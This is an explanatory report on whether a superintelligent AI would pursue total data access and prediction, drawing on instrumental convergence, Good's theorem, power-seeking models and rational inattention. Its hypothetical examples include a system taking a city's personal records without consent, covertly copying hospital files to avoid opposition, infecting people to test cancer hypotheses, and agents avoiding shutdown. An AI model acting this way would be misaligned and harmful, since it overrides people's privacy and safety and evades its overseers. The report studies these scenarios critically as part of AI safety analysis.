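# Would a superintelligent AI seek total data access and prediction?

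## What would total data access and prediction mean?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and AI researchers have tried to work out how it would behave. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to value many kinds of information, because knowing more helps them achieve those goals. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning implies a machine that reads every message and medical file, observes whatever has not been recorded, and forecasts what everyone will do next. It is far from obvious that a superintelligence would go that far, because information takes resources to gather, much of it is useless for any given purpose, and some of the future may be unpredictable however much one knows.

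### Superintelligence, agents and goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A superintelligence would therefore be excellent at prediction by definition, but how much it would choose to predict, and how much data it would take to do so, are open questions. The definition also requires broad ability. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said in October 2026 that AI models were already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, but that their abilities were "spiky" and still fell short in aspects of common sense. He thought full superintelligence might be a year to 18 months away. Such forecasts are hard to check because, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out, there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence.

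The US government recently gave "super intelligence" an official meaning much broader than the one used in this report. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers everything the statute already counted as AI, including machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations for objectives that people set. A supermarket's program for forecasting milk sales could qualify. Questions about motives arise only for the older, narrower sense of the word.

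They also arise only for agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well they serve its goals. It doesn't need feelings or consciousness; a chess program that picks the move most likely to lead to checkmate is an agent. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website about the theory of AI safety, gives the example of an airline passenger, who must have bought a ticket, but did so to get somewhere rather than because she enjoys buying tickets.

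According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones engineers could or would build. If it is right, we can't predict from a system's intelligence alone how much data it would seek, unless its final goal makes little difference. The instrumental convergence thesis makes roughly that claim: agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares such agents to drivers with different destinations who all stop for fuel.

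To compare actions whose results are uncertain, decision theorists use expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where A is the action, the sum runs over every possible outcome o, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent prefers that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with her hands free is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Now change the three values to 4, 2 and 8. She ranks the outcomes exactly as before, yet leaving the umbrella now comes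 to 4.4 and taking it to 4. How strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another matters as well as the order, and two agents who rank outcomes alike may therefore disagree over whether a fact is worth the trouble of finding out. The value of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can observe something before it decides.

A real superintelligence might not calculate expected utility, but Arbital defends the model by arguing that people could not tell the difference. Anyone who could spot a systematic flaw in a modern chess program's moves would know how to play better than the program, and no human does. Similarly, a system much better than people at pursuing its goal would look to them as if it were maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory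 of instrumental rationality, but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Unbounded value may be a problem here, because a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible has no obvious upper limit.

### Personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides an adequate definition of personal data. *CHAPTER I General provisions* defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Someone can be identified without a name, through location data, an online identifier, or a fact about her body, finances or social position. "Any information" is also broad enough to include what others infer about her. If a shop uses software to infer from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant, that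 inference relates to her just as a clinic's record would.

Whether a person can be identified from data depends partly on who holds it. In October 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data while clarifying how it applies to records without names. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the people concerned. A superintelligence would presumably have better means than any recipient the lawyers had in mind. Hospital statistics that a university couldn't link to individuals could therefore become personal data if such a system obtained them.

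### Three senses of "total"

Organizations in a city of a million people already keep enormous numbers of records, including hospital files, bank ledgers, phone companies' location logs, school reports and stored footage from shop cameras. One possible meaning of "total" data access is that a superintelligent system working in the city could read all of them, with or without anyone's permission.

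Total data access would mean being able to read every existing record and to collect information that nobody has recorded. Archives do not contain an argument in a kitchen with no microphone, a lump that a man has not yet noticed under his arm, or an opinion of the mayor that someone has never voiced. To learn these things, the system would have to install sensors, ask questions or run experiments. It could do that without being able to read the archives. For example, a system with a camera in every room but no access to old files could observe tomorrow's arguments but could not look up who had measles in 1987.

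Predicting everything accurately is different from having access to all data. On the standard reading of quantum physics, even a system with both kinds of access could not predict which atom in the hospital's radiotherapy source will decay next, because nothing anyone could record beforehand determines the answer. Good forecasts also sometimes need very little data. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead from a handful of measurements. If the city ran as regularly as a clock, a forecaster who knew its rules and took one reading could predict everything without opening a medical file. Real cities are not that regular, so total prediction without broad access is logically possible but probably not achievable in practice. More data often improves a forecast, but access and prediction are still separate activities, and the GDPR already distinguishes them. It lists collection and recording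 separately from retrieval and consultation, and it uses the term "profiling" for automated processing that evaluates people, including predicting their behaviour or movements.

Access is also an ability that may go unused. A caretaker with a master key can enter every flat in the building but may never enter one. Similarly, a system might seek access to all data in case it needs some later, and read almost nothing in the meantime. People could reasonably object to its having access even if it never read their data.

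### Where data-seeking comes from

Suppose an auditor discovers that the city's system has copied every resident's health record. The copying alone does not reveal why.

The AI might copy the records because knowing things is its final goal, or part of it. The usual formal models of information assume that knowledge is only ever a means, which Bostrom counts among the idealisations that often fail in the real world. Or it might copy them to serve an instrumental goal. Arbital describes a pure paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants only paperclips, working out the value of learning facts that could lead to more of them. Such an agent would have no interest in blood pressure for its own sake. It would copy the records only if it expected them to lead to more paperclips than it could make with the resources needed to copy them.

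A third explanation is habit. Training an AI system makes whatever behaviour scored well more likely, and that behaviour may persist where it is no longer useful. Arbital's account of human curiosity suggests how this could happen. Our ancestors learned by reinforcement long before they could reason about consequences, and their descendants evolved a drive to find things out that is separate from any use they have for the facts. People read, for example, about the marriages of film stars they will never meet. Similarly, a system that scored better in training whenever it opened more files might go on opening them for no reason connected with its task. This is only an analogy, and experiments are needed to find out whether actual systems acquire such habits.

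Finally, an AI system may collect data because its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, told it to. If the health ministry is the principal and ordered the copying, the ministry is the one that wants the data. Orders and instrumental goals easily mix. A system ordered to find tax evaders may start reading holiday photographs that no official mentioned, because the photographs help it find them.

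The auditor needs to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. If the system is following an order, the ministry can withdraw the order. If it wants the records only because they help it make decisions, it will lose interest once they can no longer improve any decision it faces. A habit may survive both changes and require retraining. A system that wants knowledge for its own sake has no reason to stop when the knowledge is no longer useful.

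### One city, five goals

We can see what difference a goal makes by keeping the city and the system the same and changing only the system's final goal. Besides answering questions, the system can search networks, pay people and install equipment. It has no rival of similar ability.

In one version, the system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example in the field that has nothing to do with anyone's private life. In a second, it must forecast how many hospital beds the city will need next winter. In a third, it must do what each of the million residents wants, though they do not all want the same things. In a fourth, it obeys a government that wants to find its critics. In the last, it must predict all of the residents' behaviour as accurately as possible, whether or not anyone has a use for the predictions.

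Engineers can't currently give a system a goal this precisely. If Anyone Builds It argues that superintelligences built with current methods could end up with an enormous variety of final goals, and that researchers would find these hard to predict or shape. A system intended as the hospital forecaster might therefore have a different goal. The five versions help us reason about goals, but they don't explain how a system would come to have one of them.

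### Three claims

The suggestion that a superintelligence would want all the data there is can be broken into claims of rising strength:

1. The weak claim: a superintelligence would value information relevant to its goal.
2. The middle claim: it would gather personal data at scale against people's wishes.
3. The strong claim: it would pursue total data access and total prediction.

The weak claim could be true even if the middle one is false. For example, a system might track steel prices closely without ever opening a personal file, or it might use only data that residents willingly gave it. A system that seized every health record in the city but ignored all the other archives would support the middle claim and count against the strong one.

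According to Arbital, a claim of instrumental convergence describes a default or a majority of cases. It is not a law about all possible minds or a prediction of what some laboratory will build, and designers may produce exceptions on purpose. The word "would" in the three claims makes most sense read the same way. No single example would therefore settle the strong claim, whether it is a hospital forecaster that leaves private data alone or a paperclip maker that seeks it out.

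Arbital also warns that a plan can be better than doing nothing and still be a poor choice. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco will get you there, but it is a poor plan if someone else sells the ticket for $400. A defender of the strong claim therefore has to show that total access would serve most goals better than less resource-intensive alternatives, not just better than having no data. Those alternatives include a well-chosen sample, a question put to the right person, or a plan that works whatever the missing facts turn out to be. The defender does not have to show that total prediction is achievable, because an agent can pursue a goal it will never reach if each step towards it is worth taking.

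## Why would an agent with almost any goal value information?

The weak claim has by far the best argument of the three, and most of that argument predates the literature on advanced AI. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that an agent which maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Some forty years later, researchers working on advanced AI reached a similar conclusion through a less rigorous argument.

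### From drives to convergent values

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. He called these tendencies drives. He argued that a system that pursues goals will model its own operation and improve itself. It will then clarify its goals, express them as a utility function, which assigns each outcome o a number U(o), and try to behave like the rational agent of economic theory. Almost every such system will protect its utility function from modification and whatever it uses to measure utility from corruption. Omohundro also described drives to avoid harm, to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

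None of the drives on this list is specifically a drive to acquire information. Two come close, but neither would lead a system to read people's bank records. A system that models its own operation gathers information only about itself, and one that protects its measuring instruments has a reason to keep at least one stream of data accurate.

Bostrom is more cautious about which systems the argument covers. He claims that convergent values would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. The five in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Information, which featured in the 2012 paper, is not listed separately in the book. It fits best under cognitive enhancement, since both lead to better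 decisions.

An agent would also want information because it helps in acquiring resources. Bostrom wrote in the book that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources. Those resources would include the world's computers, which already belong to somebody. To get hold of them, the machine would need to know where they are, who guards them and what the guards could do to stop it.

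### Good's theorem

Suppose that the paperclip maker in our imaginary city can buy a shipment of wire, which is equally likely to be sound or brittle. Sound wire would give it 100 extra boxes of paperclips. Brittle wire would jam its machines and make it lose 60 boxes. If it doesn't buy, it gains and loses nothing. Buying gains it an average of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 boxes, so without further information it buys.

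If the system can first test the wire for free, with a test that is right 80% of the time for either kind of wire, the result will be "sound" half the time. The wire is then sound with probability 0.8, and buying it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68 boxes on average. The other half of the time the result will be "brittle". Buying is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so the system does better not to buy and gets 0. With the test it can expect 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 0 = 34 boxes, which is 14 more than the 20 it could expect without the test. A test that was never wrong would let it buy exactly when the wire is sound, for an average of 0.5 × 100 = 50 boxes, so that test would be worth 30.

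The test helps only when its result changes the decision. The 80% test returns "brittle" half the time, and the system then declines a purchase that would have lost it 28 boxes on average, so the test gains it an average of 14 boxes. A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because buying after a result of "brittle" would still gain an average of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 boxes, and the system would buy whatever the result.

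Good's theorem makes the point general. Take any agent that maximises expected utility and can observe something at no cost before it acts.

1. Let a be the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent knows now, and call that expected utility V.
2. The agent's present probabilities are an average of the probabilities it would have after each possible observation e, weighted by the chance P(e) of making that observation. V is therefore an average too: V = Σ P(e) × EU(a given e). For the wire, 20 = 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × (−28).
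3. After observing e, the agent can still choose a. The best action open to it at that point therefore has an expected utility no lower than EU(a given e).
4. If every term in an average rises or stays the same, the average can't fall. Observing first and choosing afterwards therefore has an expected utility of at least V. It is higher than V if some other action would beat a after at least one observation that might occur.

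These steps don't depend on what the agent wants. A saboteur might have the reverse of the paperclip maker's preferences, gaining 60 when the wire jams the machines and losing 100 when it works. Without the test, his best choice is not to buy. With it, he buys only if the result is "brittle", and his expected gain is 0.5 × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100) = 14. The test is therefore worth 14 to him, as it is to the paperclip maker.

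The theorem assumes that the agent will use the evidence rationally and that gathering it takes no resources, whereas gathering real evidence always takes some. It also shows only that the value of evidence is at least zero, not how large it is. The residents' shoe sizes, for example, may be worth nothing to the paperclip maker, so the theorem gives it no reason to collect them. Still, if observations took no resources, an ideal agent would have no reason to refuse any of them, and total data access would be at least as good for it as any smaller collection. Much of the strong claim's plausibility comes from this idealised case.

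### Information as power

Good's theorem takes an agent's goal as given. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an agent whose goal we don't know. He models the agent as moving through a decision tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. At every point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from. Tarsney counts it as having more power in one position than in another if it can choose every lottery available in the other position and at least one more.

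Because we don't know the agent's goal, he supposes that its utility function is randomly generated, subject to three conditions. First, we have no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. Second, we can't rule out any region of possible functions in advance. Third, the chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero, because such an agent would in effect have no goal.

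According to Proposition 1 in the paper, an agent with randomly generated goals, given a choice between two positions, is more likely than not to choose the one that gives it more power in this sense. It can't do worse there, because whatever lottery it would have chosen in the weaker position is still available. For any extra lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything available in the weaker position, and the agent has some chance of having one of them. An agent that prefers none of the extra lotteries is indifferent between the positions and picks at random, so the overall probability of choosing the stronger position is above a half but below one.

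Proposition 2 covers positions that expand the agent's set of available lotteries in every direction. More money, energy or computing power might do this, since they help with nearly any project. The agent will almost surely choose such a position over a weaker one. Unless it is indifferent to everything, it can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the result will still be in the larger set. It would even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

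Without the test, the paperclip maker can buy the wire, with even odds of a gain or a jam, or decline it, with no change for certain. With the test, it can still do either by ignoring the result. It can also buy only after a "sound" result, for a 40% chance of a gain, a 10% chance of a jam and a 50% chance of no change, or only after a "brittle" result, which swaps the chances of a gain and a jam. Tarsney makes the same argument in general terms. An agent can ignore information it receives, so free information may add to the set of lotteries it can choose from but never shrinks it. He notes that this is closely related to Good's theorem.

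However, the propositions apply only when one set of lotteries contains another, and Tarsney concedes that this will rarely if ever be true of real options. Most choices open some possibilities and close others. For example, a system might spend a night copying hospital files instead of studying the steel market. Tarsney compares his results to Good's theorem, which is still informative even though gathering evidence always takes some time or resources.

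He also proves that no complete ranking could fill the gap. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers. It can rule out one outcome and face the other three with equal chances, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. An agent that would be delighted with any outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers to raise its chance, and gets 1/2 instead of 1/3. Until we know something about the agent's goals, we can't say which it will choose. The same is true when an agent must choose between two archives and has time to read only one. An agent that mainly fears disaster will want to know about the causes of disasters, and an agent with one ambition will want whatever helps with that. The weak claim allows for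 this, since it refers to information *relevant to the goal*, but it means that agents that all seek information need not all seek personal data.

### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks nearly the same question as Tarsney and gets a less dramatic answer. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random from all possible desires, and looks for options she would choose more often than if each were equally likely. He finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires in many decisions, and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

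Random desires favour predictable acts because Sia's expected utility for an act is an average over its possible outcomes. If an act has a hundred possible outcomes and we know nothing about her desires, the good and bad ones will mostly cancel out, leaving a middling average. An act with one certain outcome is more likely to have a very high or very low expected utility, just as one die shows a six far more often than ten dice average six. Since Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility, she is more likely to choose a predictable act than an unpredictable one. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, she chooses between three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

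This may be a bias against gathering information. Gallow points out that cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what she will choose once she is cleverer. She can't know what she will choose after reading an archive either. He measures predictability as the square root of the sum of the outcomes' squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and falls as the probabilities spread out. Declining the wire scores 1, buying it untested scores about 0.71, and testing it and buying only if the result is "sound" scores about 0.65.

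The bias towards later choices, by contrast, favours taking the test. Two plans skip the test, buying and not buying, while four begin with it, because Sia can decide separately what to do after each of the two results. A test with ten possible results would allow 1,024. If all the plans leave equally much to chance, Sia's favourite is probably one that begins with the test, since most of them do. Gallow's framework therefore has one bias for information and one against it, with no general rule about which is larger.

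Sia could have a reason to refuse a free test, even though Good proved that free evidence can't hurt, because Gallow lets her care about how she gets to an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. In the wire example, a box of paperclips counts the same whether or not the system tested the wire. But Sia might prefer the box she got without looking. Buying after a test would then be a different option from buying without one, and the third step of Good's proof would fail. Gallow defends letting her have such preferences as the realistic assumption, because real choices come with all their details and an agent might care about any of them.

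He is right that an agent could prefer ignorance, but that would be an odd preference for a paperclip maker. In our city, the assumption matters most for the system that must do what each resident wants. Some residents will want it not to look at their records, so looking would conflict with its goal even when the files are easy to open.

The best reply to Gallow came from a commenter on his online draft. Gallow had shown that, for any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The commenter accepted this but argued that what matters is whether her favourite plan, out of all of them, is likely to start with a step such as improving her technology. Her favourite could almost always start that way even if any two plans, compared by themselves, had equal chances. Gallow had already responded to an earlier version of this point. He said that more plans may follow from an enabling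 step but that they may also be less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger. The commenter then described a case without either effect, in which nothing is left to chance, the number of available actions never changes, and the early step only makes each later action ten times more powerful.

The commenter's case works only if Sia values similar worlds similarly. Gallow assumes instead that her desires for different worlds are independent of one another. In that case, being able to change the world more would take her to different worlds, but not to ones she is more likely to like. Independence is hard to believe of any goal one can describe, since an agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably like one with 1,001. If an agent values similar worlds similarly, it usually gains from being able to move the world further in the direction it prefers,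 and information about which way to move it becomes more useful too. Gallow's results are a good reason to distrust sweeping lists of convergent goals, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that an agent with an ordinary, describable goal would value information relevant to it.

### Agents with many values

All of this assumes an agent whose preferences fit into a single utility function. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that anything intelligent has such preferences. Evolution gave animals many separate checks on behaviour, which he calls vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. These checks often conflict, and Heylighen thinks the conflict is useful because hunger, fear and concern for others limit one another, and each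 can take over when circumstances change. He argues that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing, and that they take their goals from their users' requests.

His second argument is that an agent with one overriding goal would have too much to compute, because it would have to judge every possible step by its effect on that goal. A paperclip maker determined to remove all obstacles would need to consider termites, rust, floods, software bugs and nesting birds, then a remedy for each, and then how the remedies interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal, for instance, would stop termites but create a risk of rust. The number of combinations grows so fast that no physical computer could examine them all. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without first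 considering everything that isn't.

The frame problem makes it hard to treat Good's theorem as a description of how a real system would handle data. To calculate the exact value of an archive, a system would have to consider everything the archive might contain and the best response to each possibility. It could never finish doing this for the records of a million people. A real system must instead rely on a rough sense of which files are worth opening, and rule out most of them before it calculates anything.

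An agent doesn't need one overriding goal to have a use for information. Someone who wants to eat well, lose weight and be kind to her neighbours has three reasons to learn things instead of one. It also doesn't matter much where the goals come from. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, accepts that people impose an AI system's ends on it from outside, as a carpenter makes a bed for sleeping in. He then applies Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which holds that certain conditions become necessary once an end is in place. To forecast well how many hospital beds a city will need, a system needs figures for past admissions, whether the goal was its own or the health ministry's. Fourie adds that similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the surrounding software interact in ways that the imposed end doesn't require.

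Heylighen himself gives another reason. He doubts that an AI system could become vastly more intelligent just by rewriting its own programs, because reflection alone can't give it knowledge of the world beyond the data it already has. It must test its ideas and collect new data, which he thinks people and machines would do best together. If he is right, a system trying to become more capable would need outside information more than anything else. His objection weakens the picture of an obsessive maximiser, and with it the strong claim, but it doesn't affect the weak claim.

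### From helping to pursuing

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate when arguing about convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes about power, but the same distinctions apply to data. Even if a file would help a system, the system might not take it, and a system that did take it might not go on to take every file in the city.

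He uses money to illustrate that an agent may not pursue everything that would serve its goals. Money would serve many of his, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point about Sia, an agent with no scruples. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, then improving her mind, hoarding resources or reading your medical history would only delay her.

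Thorstad's most relevant example for information comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person to test its hypotheses. Both steps gather information relevant to the goal, and Good's theorem applies equally to both. The system would stop after the reading only if it also valued people's health and consent.

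Thorstad expects that capable systems would have such values. He put the cancer case to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, and it refused to consider infecting anyone, for the right moral reasons. He also rejects counting possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues had argued in 2021 that most ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among possible states would lead it to avoid being shut down. Thorstad replies that he values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, and that he couldn't easily have had the opposite values just because they are possible. His upbringing made them unlikely, and training might make them unlikely in a machine too.

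This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats an AI system's goals as a random draw. It also applies to Tarsney's propositions if we read them as forecasts, but Tarsney doesn't offer them as such. He leaves open the possibility that real systems will predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. The objection doesn't apply to Good's theorem, which holds for each utility function separately, including those of kind and law-abiding agents. A doctor who would never open a stranger's file still wants to know what is wrong with her own patient. Thorstad's criticism therefore doesn't refute the weak claim, and neither do the others.

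The middle claim, about taking personal data against people's wishes, doesn't follow from any of these arguments, because whether a system would do that depends on how much weight it gives those wishes. The best reply to Thorstad is that a person who declines to rob banks has other values that outweigh the money, while a machine will have such values only if its training produced them. A system can also know what people object to without caring, and a polite answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real files. How AI agents behave at work is better evidence. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason for concern.

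Defenders of the middle claim sometimes add that the drawbacks of gathering information would hardly matter to a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. I think he is only half right about data. Whatever an agent wants, copying a file takes very little time and energy away from its goal, far less than conquering a country would. But if the agent minds intruding on people, copying faster won't reduce that drawback. The paperclip maker doesn't mind, but we can't use a theorem about free evidence to determine whether the residents' records would be worth even the small effort of copying them.

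The strong claim also needs an argument about degree, which its defenders might borrow from Tarsney's discussion of absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. He argues that nearly absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless they could already expect very good results without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many competing powers, where none could hope for nearly absolute power, we could infer less from convergence about how they would behave. Our city's system has no rival of similar ability, so its situation is closer to one where nearly absolute power is attainable.

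But total data access isn't absolute power. A system that could read every file in the city still couldn't strengthen a brittle wire. And Tarsney's exception for agents that are already doing well covers many goals. A hospital forecaster with thirty winters of admission figures may already expect to be about as accurate as anyone could be. Free access to the city's bank ledgers would add options, but mostly ones the forecaster would never take.

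## When would it stop gathering information?

An agent that benefits from information still has a reason to stop gathering it when getting the next piece would hinder its goal more than help it. We can work out exactly when that happens for the paperclip maker and its shipment of wire.

### More reports on the same wire

Suppose the system can hire several inspectors. Each is right 80% of the time, whether the wire is sound or brittle, and their mistakes are independent. Because the inspectors are equally reliable, one "sound" report and one "brittle" report cancel out. The system's best choice is to buy the wire unless "brittle" reports outnumber "sound" ones.

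The first report raises the system's expected number of paperclips by 14 boxes. A second report changes the system's decision only if the first was "brittle" and the second is "sound", which happens 16% of the time. The system then buys wire it would have declined, for an average gain of 20 boxes, so the second report adds 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 boxes. The third adds slightly more than the second because it determines whether the system buys the wire whenever the first two disagree.

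| Reports | Expected boxes | Added by the last report | Left after paying 5 boxes per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 34 | 14 | 29 |
| 2 | 37.2 | 3.2 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 41.7 | 4.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 43.2 | 1.5 | 23.2 |

The system can't gain more than 30 boxes in total from reports, however many it orders, because even a test that was never wrong would gain it only 30. The same limit applies to any other data, so reading every diary in the city could not improve this decision by more than 30 boxes.

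If each report uses up 5 boxes and the system must decide in advance how many to order, it should order one. If it can read each report before ordering the next, it should buy the wire after a first "sound" but order another report after a first "brittle". It should stop once "sound" reports outnumber "brittle" ones by one, or "brittle" reports outnumber "sound" ones by two. On average, this leaves it with about 31.5 boxes instead of 29 and takes fewer than two reports.

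As reports get cheaper, the number worth buying grows much more slowly than the price falls. If the system fixes the number in advance, it should order 9 reports at half a box each, 17 at a twentieth of a box, and 27 at a two-hundredth. A thousandfold fall in price has raised the order from one report to 27. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, proved a similar result for a wide range of decisions. As reports accumulate, the value of one more eventually falls exponentially, so the number worth buying grows only with the logarithm of 1/price. Their exact theorem excludes reports with just two possible values, like these, but the numbers here follow the same pattern.

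The value of each additional piece of information can also rise before it falls. In the earlier example, a single report that was right 60% of the time was worth nothing. Two such reports are worth 2.8 boxes, because two "brittle" results would change the system's decision. Moscarini and Smith allow for such cases, in which a small sample is worthless but a larger one is not. A system that judged files one at a time might therefore wrongly dismiss an archive that is valuable as a whole.

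### Costs that remain for a superintelligence

A superintelligence could presumably gather data far more easily than we can, but doing so would still use resources. Bostrom notes that an agent may prefer less knowledge if acquiring it takes time and effort, or if storing and processing it takes up capacity. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

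Computation is one limit on gathering information that greater intelligence doesn't remove. A processor that is comparing bank ledgers can't design a better paperclip machine at the same time. If the system becomes a thousand times faster, it can read more ledgers in an hour, but it also gives up a thousand times more design work by spending the hour on them.

Delay can matter even more. Suppose that each day the system waits, there is a 10% chance that another customer takes the wire. A perfect test that took seven days would leave it with 0.48 × 50, or about 24 boxes on average. The 80% test, if it took one day, would leave it with 0.9 × 34, or about 31, so the system should prefer the less accurate test. Thinking faster wouldn't shorten some delays, such as the hospital forecaster's wait for January's admissions.

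Storage and sensors take up physical resources. A camera in each of the city's kitchens needs metal, power, a network connection and occasional repairs, and the paperclip maker could turn that metal into paperclips instead. Copying existing records takes far fewer resources than observing what nobody has recorded, so a system might obtain all existing records long before it was worth observing everything else.

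Visible collection also provokes opposition. Residents who find a camera in the kitchen may cover it, go to court or cut the power. Those who leave it alone may behave differently, which makes the data less useful. The system could hide its sensors or overpower the objectors, but either would take resources. This gives it a reason to collect less, or to collect unnoticed. For example, secretly copying the hospital's files would probably provoke less resistance than installing a million cameras.

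### Rational inattention

Economists have a formal theory of what to ignore when processing is limited. In the model that Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed, a person's actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity, as if everything she knew about the world had to reach her down a narrow telephone line. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the theory that grew from this idea. It assumes that all information is available but that processing it is costly, and that the agent can choose which information to process. In a common version, the agent chooses what to observe and how to act so as to maximise

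EU − λ × I,

where EU is its expected utility, I is the amount of information it processes and λ is the cost of each unit. The theory measures information by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. Learning how a fair coin landed provides one bit. So does learning for certain whether the wire is sound, since the odds are even. A report that is right 80% of the time provides about 0.28 bits.

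If processing one bit of information reduced output by 30 boxes, a perfect test would leave the paperclip maker no better off, because the test's 30-box benefit would be canceled out. The 80% report would add 14 boxes and use up about 8, for a net gain of nearly 6. The best test the system could design for itself would use 0.37 bits and yield a net gain of about 7 boxes. It would approve about 94% of sound wire but reject only about 72% of brittle wire. The error rates differ because turning down sound wire forgoes 100 boxes, while buying brittle wire loses only 60.

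The theory therefore predicts how many mistakes an agent will tolerate, which ones, and how much detail it will want. If the paperclip maker will buy the wire at any strength above some minimum, it has no reason to measure the wire's exact strength. Maćkowiak and colleagues add that agents respond more closely to the facts when the stakes rise or information becomes easier to process, so a superintelligence would pay attention to much that people ignore, though its capacity would still be finite.

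This is better evidence against total prediction than against total access. The theory limits what an agent processes, not what it could look up, so a system might still copy whole archives if copying took far fewer resources than analysis. The theory also assumes that an agent can choose how best to direct its attention without using any attention to do so, which the frame problem makes doubtful for any real system.

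### When knowing does harm

In the cases so far, an agent can expect to do at least as well with information as without it, ignoring the resources used to obtain it, as Good's theorem implies. In other cases, each of which violates a condition of the theorem, an agent would be worse off even with information that took no resources to obtain.

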